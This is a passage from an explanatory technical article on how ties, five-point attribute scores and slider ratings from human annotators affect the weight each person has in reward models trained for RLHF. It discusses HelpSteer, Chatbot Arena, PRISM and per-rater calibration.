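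That last result is weaker than it looks, because the model that beat ordinary DPO was probably unchanged by its training. Standard DPO starts from a model whose implied reward gaps are all zero, which already minimises the tie loss, so training on ties alone should have no effect. The comparison mainly shows that learning from forced choices between near-equal responses can do harm. Liu, Ge and Zhu name the absence of human-labelled ties as the main limitation of their work.

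Chen and colleagues also had to construct their ties. For translation, they paired the two versions of each sentence whose automatic quality scores were closest. Giving these pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better version as the winner, lowered performance. With either tie model, performance stayed about as good as with training on clear preferences alone, and the language model drifted less from its starting point. On held-out translation pairs, the Rao-Kupper version correctly identified 72% of ties and 75% of clear preferences, compared with 33% and 87% for ordinary DPO trained on clear preferences.

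### Ties that people declared

Wang and colleagues got the 0 labels in HelpSteer3-Preference by averaging labels that favoured opposite responses, as in NVIDIA's earlier dataset. No annotator declared these ties, and a 0 doesn't mean that any of them thought the responses were equal.

In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had professional annotators compare 182,000 pairs of generated videos on visual quality, motion quality and fit to the prompt, and allowed them to declare ties. They trained one reward model with the ordinary loss and another with the Rao-Kupper loss, setting theta to 5, which implies that equally good videos tie two-thirds of the time. The next table gives both models' accuracy on a separate benchmark.

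| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary loss, ties included | Rao-Kupper, ties included | Ordinary loss, ties excluded | Rao-Kupper, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 52.3 | 60.5 | 77.1 | 76.3 |
| Motion quality | 59.4 | 64.6 | 73.5 | 72.4 |
| Fit to the prompt | 53.1 | 53.6 | 71.6 | 72.1 |

Modelling ties helped the reward model recognise them on two of the three qualities, but did not help it pick the winner when annotators preferred one video. For motion quality, random scores reach 59% accuracy with ties included, apparently because about 59% of pairs were ties, so the ordinary model had learned almost nothing about when videos tie. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on faster video generation, describes the same loss and gives the same reason for using it, which is that an ordinary reward model often gives tied videos very different scores.

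Three people judged each pair in the video data, and a reviewer settled disagreements. If one annotator picks X and two declare a tie, the reviewer chooses the label. An annotator who refuses to declare ties therefore gains less influence than they would if every annotator's label entered the loss, because much of it goes to the reviewer.

The most visible human ties come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous language models. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three sets of its votes, about 160,000 in total, of which 30–40% were draws. In Arena ratings, a draw usually counts as evidence that the two models are equally good and moves their ratings closer together. Tang and colleagues ignored draws when updating the ratings, then predicted later votes, including draws. Averaged over the datasets, prediction accuracy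 rose by 0.5% to 3.0% in relative terms, depending on the rating system. Ignoring the same number of votes at random did not improve accuracy.

Some researchers think draws depend mostly on the question. They had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. How close the two competing models' own ratings were barely predicted draws.

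By contrast, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that the tie rate in Chatbot Arena data fell clearly as the margin between two models grew. Ties made up 11.4% of votes for the median pair of models but 21.1% for pairs whose other votes split almost evenly. The two studies' overall tie rates are so far apart that they may not have counted the same votes as ties. They also measured closeness differently, one by overall ratings and the other by votes between the two models.

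Neither finding carries over directly to reward models, which score responses rather than language models. If two language models both answer "4" to the same sum, the tie is poor evidence that the models are equally capable but excellent evidence that the answers are equally good, so a reward model should learn from it. The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models each use a single tie parameter, which causes a problem if people declare ties more readily on some kinds of prompt. The same gap in quality will then produce different tie rates, and some of that difference will show up in the fitted rewards.

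### Whether to force a choice

The usual argument against a tie option is that people will use it to avoid thinking, which is why NVIDIA left out zero. There is some evidence that annotators can notice differences they don't report unless asked. *SAM Audio* (2025), on a system that isolates sounds in recordings, had evaluators score two outputs side by side and added a preference question as a tie-breaker. The difference between the two scores grew by about 0.15 points on average, and agreement between evaluators rose, which should not have happened if the extra answers had been random.

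Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, argue that forcing annotators to choose between videos of similar quality adds noise to the labels. Their annotators' raw agreement was 55% when comparing videos and 77% when passing or failing one video at a time. This shows that comparison is the harder task, but it doesn't test a tie option. The researchers doubt that a tie option would solve the problem, because it is difficult to standardise when people should use it. They collect pass-or-fail labels instead and treat two passing videos as tied, with half a vote each. They don't do the same for two failing videos, because one may be far worse.

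How much harm the noise does depends on how annotators choose when they see no difference. If they choose at random, a hundred labels on one pair leave an error of about 0.2 in the fitted gap, and more labels reduce it. More labels don't remove the bias that arises when annotators break ties by the same rule. NVIDIA told annotators to pick the shorter response, and others may tend to pick the more confident one or the one they read first. The reward model then learns a preference for brevity or confidence that nobody holds, and Liu, Ge and Zhu's assumption of random choice fails.

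*A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) calls the "no preference" option controversial and advises against offering it when the answers will be analysed with the guide's own software, which cannot model ties. The guide's simulated observers had randomly varying thresholds for declaring a tie, because real observers are unlikely to agree about when two things look the same.

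Forcing a choice gives every annotator a full vote on each pair they judge, so nobody gains influence by refusing to declare ties. The disadvantage is that an annotator who is nearly indifferent counts as much as one who cares a great deal.

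## HelpSteer's five-point scores on several attributes

Annotators can score each response separately instead of comparing responses, and a reward model can learn to predict the scores. The difference between two scores then measures the strength of a preference in points. NVIDIA collected such scores for HelpSteer in 2023 and HelpSteer2 in 2024. Under the usual loss for such data, an annotator who spreads their scores twice as widely has twice the influence on which response the reward model scores higher.

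### How NVIDIA collected the scores

*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes 37,120 responses, each scored from 0 to 4 on five attributes. Helpfulness is the overall usefulness of the response. Correctness covers false statements and missing information, and coherence covers clarity and consistency. Complexity is the level of education a reader would need, and verbosity is how long-winded the response is for the question asked. About 200 annotators in the United States scored the responses after a training course that ended with a test on 35 samples. One annotator scored each response, independently of the other responses to the same prompt.

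The guidelines define every level in words. A helpfulness score of 4 means the response is "extremely helpful" and fits the spirit of the request, 2 means it helps partially but misses the overall goal, and 0 means it misses the point completely. For complexity, 0 means language a child can follow and 4 means language only an expert could have written.

The complexity and verbosity scores describe a response but don't measure how good it is. An annotator who likes long answers and one who dislikes them should give the same response the same verbosity score. Their preferences should affect only the helpfulness score.

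The second dataset, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), contains two responses to each of 10,681 prompts. About 1,000 US annotators scored them, with at least three people scoring each response and two more joining if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Each annotator scored the two responses to a prompt one after the other. The researchers wanted the gap between the scores to reflect how much better one response was, so these scores are partly comparisons.

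HelpSteer has only one score per response, which is too few to calculate agreement between annotators. HelpSteer2 reports agreement as weighted kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scores collected | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After clearer instructions and removals | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
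| Final dataset | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

The low kappa for coherence may overstate how much annotators disagreed. The average coherence score was 3.64 out of 4, and when nearly every response gets a 3 or a 4, chance agreement is high, so even a few differences lower kappa sharply. The low figures for complexity and verbosity are more concerning, because these attributes are meant to be descriptions that don't depend on taste.

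Clearer instructions account for only part of the improvement. NVIDIA and its vendor, Scale AI, also kept only the three most similar scores, dropped about 10% of the tasks for disagreement on helpfulness, and removed the work of annotators who were "untrusted" or consistently disagreed with others. In total, they excluded about half of the annotations. Removing an annotator's work sets that annotator's weight to zero on every prompt, which no choice of loss function can do.

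Some of those people may have been careless, but others may have had unusual tastes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, released the individual HelpSteer2 scores from before the filtering. In 24% of pairs, annotators disagreed about which response was more helpful, even after the researchers set aside pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference. The researchers read a sample of these pairs and looked for causes of the disagreement, often finding several per pair. Verbosity played a part in 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, formatting in 32%, and errors in a response in 24%.

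### Squared error and the spread of a person's scores

A reward model that predicts scores is called a regression reward model. NVIDIA's versions are language models with a small extra layer that outputs five numbers, one per attribute. Training minimises the squared error, which for a single response and a single attribute is

sum over annotators i of (r − a_i)²,

where r is the predicted score and a_i is the score from annotator i. The slope is the sum of 2(r − a_i), which is zero when r is the average of the scores. Each score pulls the prediction towards itself with a strength proportional to its distance. If the model predicts 4, a score of 1 pulls three times as hard as a score of 3. Under a forced choice, no label can push with a strength above 1, but here only the ends of the scale limit the pull.

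If the same n people score X and Y, the fitted reward gap is the average of their individual gaps:

d = (1/n) × sum of [a_i(X) − a_i(Y)].

To separate what people think from how they use the scale, let m_i be annotator i's average score over many responses and s_i the standard deviation of their scores. Then a_i(X) = m_i + s_i z_i(X), where z_i(X) is the number of standard deviations by which X lies above that person's own average. The averages m_i cancel in the gap, leaving

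d = (1/n) × sum of s_i [z_i(X) − z_i(Y)].

An annotator's relative opinions, the z values, therefore count in proportion to s_i. An annotator whose scores have a standard deviation of 1.6 has 3.2 times the weight of one whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. The largest possible standard deviation on a five-point scale is 2, which occurs when someone gives the lowest score half the time and the highest score the other half.

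Suppose one annotator scores four responses 5, 4, 2 and 1 (standard deviation about 1.6). Another thinks the last two are better and scores the same responses 3, 3, 4 and 4 (standard deviation 0.5). The averages are 4, 3.5, 3 and 2.5, so the fitted ranking matches the first annotator's, and the second annotator's scores only narrow the gaps.

An annotator's scores may be widely spread because of strong opinions, the habits of scale use that Raj measured, or an unusually mixed batch of responses. Squared error is calculated the same way in all three cases.

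An annotator's tendency to score high or low overall matters less, because it cancels out when the same people score both responses. HelpSteer has one annotator per response, so a generous annotator could score one response and a strict annotator the other. The first response could then get the higher score even if either annotator would have scored the two equally.

The written levels fix the unit and give the scores a meaning across prompts, so a regression model's 4 is supposed to mean the same thing on every prompt. Bradley-Terry rewards lack this shared meaning because comparisons fix only the reward differences between responses to the same prompt. As Wang and colleagues point out, a response with a reward of 4 on one prompt need not be better than a response with a 2 on another.

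HelpSteer's five levels are ordered descriptions, but squared error treats them as equally spaced. The step from "mostly helpful" to "extremely helpful" counts as much as the step from useless to barely usable, though I doubt many users would value the two steps equally.

The running example can use scores from 1 to 5, since adding a point to every HelpSteer score doesn't change the differences between scores. A, who strongly prefers X, gives X a 5 and Y a 1. B and C, who mildly prefer Y, each give X a 3 and Y a 4. The average is 3.67 for X and 3 for Y, so X wins by 0.67.

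This is also the average of the three utility gaps, +4, −1 and −1. If a point meant the same amount of utility to everyone, a model trained with squared error would rank responses by the sum of utilities, within the limits of the scale. A's scores already differ by 4, the most the scale allows, so they would still differ by 4 if A cared ten times as much.

### The average and the median

B can reverse this result by scoring X 1 and Y 5, which moves the reward gap by a full point and makes Y win. Each point of exaggeration moves the gap by a third of a point, whichever response is ahead. A can't respond with more extreme scores, so the annotators with mild preferences again have the most to gain from exaggerating.

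*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) gives a similar example on a scale from 0 to 10. One evaluator thinks a response deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6. An honest 3 would make the average 5. Reporting 0 instead would lower the average to 4, which is closer to 3. The median, or middle score, is 6 in both cases.

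The median depends only on which side of it each score falls. The evaluator's score is already below 6, so lowering it further doesn't change the median. A developer could train a reward model towards the median by replacing squared error with absolute error, the sum of |r − a_i|. Each score then pulls on r with the same strength, however far away it is.

The next table applies both rules to the running example.

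| A's scores for X and Y | B's scores | C's scores | Gap between averages | Gap between medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 1 | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 | +0.67 | −1 |
| 4 and 3 | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 | −0.33 | −1 |
| 5 and 1 | 1 and 5 | 3 and 4 | −0.33 | −1 |
| 5 and 1 | 1 and 5 | 1 and 5 | −1.33 | −4 |

With medians, B gains nothing by exaggerating alone, but B and C can widen Y's lead if they both exaggerate. The disadvantage is that A's scores make no difference while B and C agree. The medians are 3 and 4 whether A finds Y slightly worse or dangerous. In Conitzer and colleagues' example, the honest dissenter also does worse under the median, 6, than under the average, 5.

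The median does not always follow the majority either. Suppose three people score responses X and Y as 5 and 4, 2 and 1, and 2 and 3. Two of the three prefer X, and X has the higher average, but X's median is 2 and Y's is 3. Each response's median is calculated separately, without regard to who gave which score, so the medians may not reflect how people would have compared the two responses.

Conitzer and colleagues call the median strategyproof provided that each person only wants a response's result to be as close as possible to their own rating. Annotators who care about which response wins can still manipulate it. Suppose B's honest scores are 3 for X and 4 for Y, and two other people give X scores of 2 and 5 and Y scores of 2 and 3. Both medians are 3. If B scores X 1 instead, X's median falls to 2 and Y wins. B gets the winner B wanted, even though X's median is now further from B's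 honest rating.

NVIDIA's cleaning also protects against a single extreme score by averaging only the three most similar scores. In slides on the dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues give the example of five scores, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4. The average of all five is 0.8, but the three most similar average 0, so the 4 has no effect.

In the running example, the scores for Y are three points apart, so NVIDIA would have recruited two more annotators. If both had scored like B and C, NVIDIA would have excluded A's scores and Y would have won. But if A had given Y a 2 instead of a 1, no scores would have been more than two points apart, all three annotators' scores would have counted, and X would have won by 0.33. Under these rules, an annotator who wants to sway the result would do best to exaggerate moderately, and needs a good guess at the others' scores.

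To test what a regression model learns from contested pairs, Zhang and colleagues trained one on combined HelpSteer2 scores and subtracted the lower predicted score in each pair from the higher. The average gap was 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner and 1.22 where they disagreed. They conclude that reward models treat divisive pairs much like settled ones. The evidence for this is mixed, because the gap was 0.86 even on pairs that most annotators considered tied. This gap can never be negative, so prediction errors inflate it, and 1.22 is about halfway between the figures for ties and for agreement.

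Training on every annotator's score separately reduced the gaps to 0.68 for agreed pairs and 0.34 for ties. The researchers instead propose predicting a distribution of scores for each response, which preserves the disagreement that averaging would remove.

### Combining five attributes into one reward

Reinforcement learning requires a single number, so developers have to combine the five predicted scores. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), which describes a large NVIDIA model trained partly with HelpSteer2, a weighted sum can do this. Each annotator's weight then depends on the sum's coefficients as well as on the spread of that person's scores.

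On the model card for NVIDIA's *Llama3-70B-SteerLM-RM*, a reward model trained on HelpSteer2, the company recommends

reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence + 0.55 × complexity − 0.4 × verbosity.

Wang and colleagues found these weights by searching for the values that performed best on RewardBench. The weights therefore reflect which responses the benchmark's creators labelled as better in a mixture of chat, safety, mathematics and coding tasks, not any annotator's statement that correctness should count twice as much as brevity.

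An example from the annotation guidelines shows how the sum works. A user asks whether a paragraph contains any religious comments, yes or no. The response "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 0 for complexity and verbosity, so its reward is 7.6. A full sentence with the same answer gets 3 for helpfulness, 1 for complexity and 2 for verbosity, with the other scores unchanged, so its reward is 6.7. The annotator's lower helpfulness score accounts for 0.65 of the 0.9 difference. The other 0.25 comes from the developers' view that verbosity is bad and complexity is good.

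How much an attribute matters in practice depends on its coefficient and on how much its scores vary.

| Attribute | Coefficient | Standard deviation in HelpSteer2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 1.27 | 0.83 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 1.27 | 1.02 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | 0.76 | −0.30 |

The coefficient for correctness is less than twice that for coherence, but correctness has about 3.5 times the effect on the weighted sum. Helpfulness and correctness scores have a correlation of 0.94 in HelpSteer2, so the sum nearly counts one judgment twice, with a combined coefficient of 1.45.

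When an annotator raises a score by one point, the combined reward changes by that attribute's coefficient divided by the number of annotators. Correctness has the largest coefficient, so exaggerating a correctness score changes the reward most. Suppose there are three annotators. J and K both score Y one point above X on helpfulness and correctness, and score the two responses equally on everything else. L prefers X and gives the two responses opposite extreme scores on one attribute and equal scores on the other four. J and K together contribute −0.97 to the reward gap (X minus Y). L contributes 1.07 if the extreme scores are on correctness, enough to outweigh J and K, but only 0.60 if they are on coherence.

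The table below gives the resulting gap for each attribute L might choose. The second set of coefficients is the one Wang and colleagues used for their 340-billion-parameter model: 0.3, 0.74, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33, in the same order. (The paper prints the first as "0, 3", apparently a typing error.)

| Attribute on which L is extreme | Gap with the 70B coefficients | Gap with the 340B coefficients |
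|---|---|---|
| Correctness | +0.10 | +0.29 |
| Helpfulness | −0.10 | −0.29 |
| Complexity | −0.23 | −0.07 |
| Coherence | −0.37 | −0.08 |
| Verbosity | −0.43 | −0.25 |

X wins only if L gives an extreme score on correctness. With the 340B coefficients, an extreme helpfulness score is the least effective choice, although helpfulness is the attribute meant to capture L's overall opinion. The two sets of coefficients came from the same kind of search on the same benchmark, so an annotator could hardly have predicted the difference. An annotator who is habitually strict about facts gains the same advantage without intending to.

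The negative coefficient on verbosity can make an honest annotator's scores favour the response they like less. Suppose an annotator prefers a very detailed response to a terse one. They score it one point higher on both helpfulness and correctness, and give it 4 for verbosity and the terse one 0. Their contribution is proportional to 0.65 + 0.8 − 1.6 = −0.15, which favours the terse response. To support the response they prefer, they would have to understate its verbosity.

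NVIDIA sometimes used only three of the five attributes. When Wang and colleagues used the 70B reward model to train language models with PPO and DPO, they kept only the coefficients for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, so annotators' verbosity scores did not directly affect the reward.

SteerLM, the training method for which NVIDIA originally collected the scores, does not use the weighted sum. It trains a language model to write responses with requested attribute scores, and the developer chooses which scores to request. In 2023, Wang and colleagues usually requested 4 on all five HelpSteer attributes, including verbosity. A year later, with responses about three times as long in the new dataset, they found that requesting 2 for complexity and verbosity worked better. The annotators' task had barely changed, but the researchers were now aiming for a lower verbosity score.

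Users could also make this choice themselves. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses the HelpSteer2 attributes to define many targets and tests how well models can meet each one. *ORBIT* (2026) steers models, without further training, towards more helpful, more coherent and less verbose responses on HelpSteer prompts. Letting users set the targets removes the developers' fixed coefficients, but the scores that define "helpful" or "verbose" are still averages over annotators.

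The simplest way to remove the second layer is to train on helpfulness alone, so that an annotator's weight depends only on the spread of their helpfulness scores. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues found that a model trained this way scored 93.0 on RewardBench, slightly higher than the 92.4 for one trained on all five attributes.

### Preferences between responses with equal scores

A five-point scale can't record every preference, because a person may find two responses "mostly helpful" and still prefer one of them. Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference scored both responses before choosing between them. When the two helpfulness scores were equal, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one response in 45.5% of cases.

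More than a quarter of the pairs had equal scores, including about one in eight of all pairs where annotators did have a preference. Otherwise, the preference labels matched the differences in helpfulness scores well, with a correlation of 0.90. In 7.4% of all pairs, there was no overall preference even though the helpfulness scores differed by at least one point. Wang and colleagues attribute these cases to disagreements between annotators that averaged out.

 

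The 45.5% figure probably overstates how many real preferences the scores hid, because both the scores and the preference labels combine several people's answers. Averages of 2.67 and 3.33 both round to 3, so rounding may have produced some of the equal scores. Several indifferent annotators who followed NVIDIA's rule of picking the shorter response would also appear to have a consistent preference.

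Some of the preferences hidden by equal scores must still be real, and missing them affects annotator weight. Under squared error, someone who gives both responses a 4 pulls the gap between them towards zero, much as a declared tie does. Under a forced choice, the same person would cast a full vote. If B and C in the running example had used the scale a little more coarsely and scored both responses 3, X's lead would have doubled from 0.67 to 1.33, even though their preferences had not changed.

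## PRISM's 0 to 100 sliders and calibration for each rater

A slider can record small preferences that a five-point scale misses, but it also gives annotators more room to differ in how they use the scale. PRISM, a public dataset from 2024, includes slider scores and a persistent ID for each participant, so researchers can see how each person uses the scale and try to correct for it. They can't do this when a dataset pools anonymous labels.

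### How participants used the slider

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and living in 38. Participants talked to language models about topics they chose, including controversial ones. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". In each later turn, the highest-scoring model gave two answers. The dataset contains 68,371 scored responses from 21 models.

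The slider recorded a number from 1 to 100, but participants never saw it, because Kirk and colleagues didn't want earlier numbers to influence later ones. They also gave participants no guidelines on what makes an answer good. PRISM's participants had only the two end labels, whereas HelpSteer's written levels give each point some shared meaning. The researchers chose a slider partly so people could express how strongly they preferred an answer, but they acknowledge that such scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are.

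The scores bunch at 1, 50 and 100. A 50 doesn't always reflect a judgement, because it can mean that the participant never moved the slider. On the opening turn, most participants used more than half of the range.

In 40 cases, two or more participants scored the same answer to the same prompt, and their highest and lowest scores were 35.4 points apart on average. Eight people gave the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?" scores from 21 to 100. When one person received identical answers from different models, that person's scores differed by only 5.8 points on average. People usually scored those identical answers side by side, which makes consistency easy, but the gap is still large.

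Kirk and colleagues also calculated normalised scores by subtracting each participant's average and dividing by their standard deviation. They point out that a participant who scores nearly everything low may just use the slider differently from one who scores nearly everything high, in which case normalising is the right correction. But the low scorer may instead come from a community that all the models serve badly, and normalising would then remove the evidence of that. They say PRISM can't distinguish these explanations.

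In PRISM's own analysis, raw and normalised scores ranked the 21 models in the same order. This is only weak evidence that the choice between them doesn't matter for reward modelling. Each model's average covers about 1,400 scores from participants who were assigned models at random, so differences in how people use the scale largely cancel out. But a reward model learns from individual responses, each usually scored by only one person, so those differences don't average out.

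### A slope and an offset for each rater

Raj uses PRISM's identifiers to predict each person's scores more accurately. The method starts with an ordinary pooled reward model, in this case a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters trained on about 21,000 pairs of PRISM responses. It then fits a straight line to each rater's scores:

score = slope_j × r + offset_j + error,

where r is the reward model's output and j is the rater. The slope is this person's slider points per unit of r, and the offset is the score they would tend to give a response with r = 0.

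A line fitted to a handful of scores is unreliable, so the next step estimates how far each slope could be off by chance. This sampling variance, V_j, is smaller for people who scored many responses and whose responses varied widely in r. Raj also needs the true variance of slopes between people, tau². The estimate is the variance of all the fitted slopes minus the average V_j, or zero if that is negative. Each rater then gets the weight

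omega_j = tau² / (tau² + V_j),

and the final slope is

omega_j × (own slope) + (1 − omega_j) × (population slope).

The offsets get the same treatment. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes shrinkage, and it is much older than RLHF.

Suppose the population slope is 10, tau² is 9, and a rater's own fitted slope is 20. If V_j is 3, omega_j is 0.75 and the final slope is 17.5. A rater with a quarter as many scores, and otherwise similar data, would have a V_j of 12 and a final slope of 14.3, which is closer to the population slope because the method gives less weight to a rater's own data when there is less of it.

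Raj tested the method on 1,394 raters by predicting scores left out when fitting the lines. The error is the root mean squared error, in slider points.

| Method | Error on held-out scores |
|---|---|
| No calibration | 27.13 |
| One common line for all raters | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Fitting a separate line for each rater, with shrinkage, reduced the error by 8.58% compared with the common line. Most of that reduction came from using separate lines. Shrinkage also lowered the number of scores a rater needs before a personal line does as well as the common one, from about 20 to five. At around three scores, the shrunken line is still worse than the common one.

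Predictions improved for 71.9% of raters but got worse for 28.1%. Shrinkage affects raters with few scores most, so Raj recommends checking minority raters separately in case they often have little data. An error of 23 points also leaves a lot unexplained, so scale use is only part of why people's scores are hard to predict.

Demographic information is a poor substitute for identifiers. Of six characteristics Raj tested, only gender had a statistically reliable link to raters' offsets, and it explained less than 2% of their variance. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *PluriHarms*, where 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Demographic and psychological traits alone explained about 2% of the variance in ratings, or 7% when the researchers allowed the traits to interact.

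### What calibration leaves unchanged

Raj also tested the two parts of the correction separately. On PRISM, personal offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46% and personal slopes alone by 0.74%, so most of the gain comes from knowing who tends to score high or low overall. That gain matters little for annotator weight, because offsets cancel when the same person scores both responses. Slopes can affect weight, but they contributed little here.

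This split may not hold elsewhere. On PluriHarms, either part alone made the predictions worse, while the two together reduced the error by 9.66%.

A person's slope depends on how closely their scores follow the pooled reward, as well as on how much of the scale they use. Someone who uses the whole slider but has unusual tastes can get a slope near zero, just like someone who scores everything between 48 and 52. Raj finds that PRISM's slopes vary mainly because people have different values rather than because their ratings are noisy. A low slope often doesn't mean that someone used only a narrow part of the scale.

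The calibrated lines ranked the higher-scored response first in 68.34% of pairs, the same as the common line. Raj proves that the two must match whenever all the slopes are positive, because a rising line never changes which of two responses is predicted to score higher. One rater in the sample had a slightly negative slope, but this didn't affect the measured accuracy. If one person prefers X and another prefers Y, the calibrated system predicts the same winner for both, so it is wrong about one of them. Averaging the predictions over all raters wouldn't change the ranking, because the average of rising lines is also a rising line.

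Calibration therefore leaves each rater's weight in the pooled reward model unchanged. Raj's reward model learned from pairs, so a rater's weight depended on how much data they supplied, not on the spread of their scores. Raters in the calibration data gave between 6 and 144 scores each. Calibration does help predict how a particular person will respond, which is useful for a product that adapts to its users.

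Raj describes a variant that does change the trained model, by relabelling the preference pairs with the corrected reward and training a new language model on them with DPO. Accuracy on pairs from new users rose by 8.8 percentage points for a Llama model and 12.9 for a Mistral model. Calibration may not have caused these gains. If the same rater scored both responses in a pair, a positive slope can't change their order, so the new label is the pooled reward model's choice. Relabelling could then raise accuracy by replacing noisy individual answers with the consensus, which would reduce the influence of people with unusual tastes.

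### Two raters with the same conviction

To change an annotator's weight, developers have to correct the scores before they train the reward model. Suppose annotators S and T have equally strong preferences but use the slider differently. Over many responses, S's scores stay between 40 and 60, with a standard deviation of 6, while T's range from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 30. S prefers response X and T prefers response Y.

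The next table compares three ways of combining their scores. The first averages the raw scores. The second keeps only which response each person preferred and fits the Bradley-Terry model to those preferences. The third divides each person's score gap by that person's standard deviation before averaging. Positive numbers favour X. The columns use different units, so only the signs and the patterns within each column are comparable.

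| Strength of preference | S's scores for X and Y | T's scores for X and Y | Raw scores | Pairwise choices | Divided by own spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 60 and 40 | 0 and 100 | −40 | 0 | 0 |
| Both mild | 52 and 48 | 40 and 60 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| S strong, T mild | 60 and 40 | 40 and 60 | 0 | 0 | +1.33 |
| S mild, T strong | 52 and 48 | 0 and 100 | −48 | 0 | −1.33 |

Raw scores give T five times S's weight, so S's strongest preference only just offsets one of T's mild ones. Pairwise choices give both people the same weight but don't record how strong each preference is. Dividing each person's scores by their spread gives equally strong preferences the same weight and still lets a strong preference outweigh a mild one.

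Differences in how raters use the scale can affect the pairwise method again if developers treat small score differences as ties. Kirk and colleagues recommend a tie threshold of 5 to 10 points for PRISM, based on how much one person's scores for identical answers vary. With a threshold of 5, S's mild preference of 4 points becomes a tie, while T's equally mild preference of 20 points still counts as a vote, so Y wins. A threshold proportional to the spread of each person's scores would avoid this.

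In the running example, suppose A gives X a 90 and Y a 10, while B and C each give X a 50 and Y a 70. The gaps are then in the same 4 to 1 to 1 ratio as the utilities. X wins by 13.3 points on raw scores, and Y wins by 0.69 on pairwise choices. The result after rescaling depends on how the annotators scored other responses. If all three have a standard deviation of 25, X wins by 0.53. If A's is 40 and the others' are 10, Y wins by 0.67. Y wins whenever A's scores are more than twice as spread out as B's and C's, because A's preference for X is then less unusual compared with A's other scores.

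Rescaling also stops annotators from gaining influence by stretching all their scores, since the standard deviation stretches by the same factor. But they can still concentrate their influence on one comparison. Suppose B scores 50 responses, giving X a 0, Y a 100 and everything else a 50. B's standard deviation is only 10, so the gap between X and Y counts as 10 standard deviations, compared with 3.3 for T's largest gap. B expresses no preference among the other 48 responses, but that may matter little to someone who cares about only one issue.

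### What rescaling erases

However, T may use the whole slider because T cares more about the answers. S might find most answers acceptable, while T depends on them for medical advice. Dividing ratings by each person's spread would then remove a real difference in intensity and give S more influence than a sum of utilities would.

Raw scores can be used to compare how strongly different people feel only if a point on the slider means the same to everyone, and nothing in PRISM's interface ensures that it does. Rescaling instead assumes that everyone's preferences are equally strong overall, but at least it doesn't give more weight to people who move the slider further. It also keeps the differences in strength within each person's own scores, as the table shows.

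A more practical problem is that PRISM participants scored different responses. Someone who happened to get four similar answers each time will have a small spread for that reason alone, and rescaling will magnify whatever differences they recorded. Long conversations also narrow the spread, because after the opening turn participants saw two answers from a model they already liked, and their scores were higher and closer together. If developers calculate the spread from all turns, people who kept talking will tend to get more weight in the reward model. Kirk and colleagues show normalised scores calculated from all turns and from opening turns only.

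PluriHarms avoids part of this problem because everyone rated the same prompts, so differences in spread can't come from different material. Li and colleagues also gave an example for each end of the scale, with a question about the weather in Seattle at 0 and a request for help with trafficking children at 100. Two people who accept those examples have more reason to mean the same thing by 50 than two PRISM participants do. The ratings then have a common meaning as judgements of harm, but they don't measure how much each person minds the harm.

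### Removing inconsistent annotators

A wide spread can also come from noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings don't reflect a stable preference, and that developers should check whether they do before deciding how to combine them. Their reanalysis of PRISM and PluriHarms found that one PRISM participant scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. When two PluriHarms prompts made the same request in different words, 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

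They also report that the typical PRISM participant gave conflicting scores, at least 15 points apart, to more than half of similar pairs. The rate was similar in their robustness check, which used about 44,000 pairs. PRISM's opening turns contain nearly as many pairs of competing answers, about 42,000, so the check may mostly count people who scored two different answers to the same prompt differently. In their main analysis of near-identical content, the rate was 20% among 683 pairs.

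According to the paper's abstract, removing inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by over 13 points out of 100. These are the paper's best-known results, and both come from PluriHarms alone.

To measure inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator, they divided the variance of ratings within a theme by the variance expected from a random selection of that person's ratings. Dividing removes the effect of scale use, so S and T would get the same ratio if they held the same opinions.

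The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher than the less consistent half. If the groups are equally large, dropping the less consistent one raises the overall average by about half that difference, or 6.6 points.

The researchers simulated panels of five annotators who each judged whether a prompt's harm was above or below 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of consistent annotators reached a different majority verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels of inconsistent annotators did so on 11. The figure in the abstract probably combines the two, since they total 28 prompts, or 18.7%. Removing only the inconsistent annotators would then have changed about 11% of verdicts.

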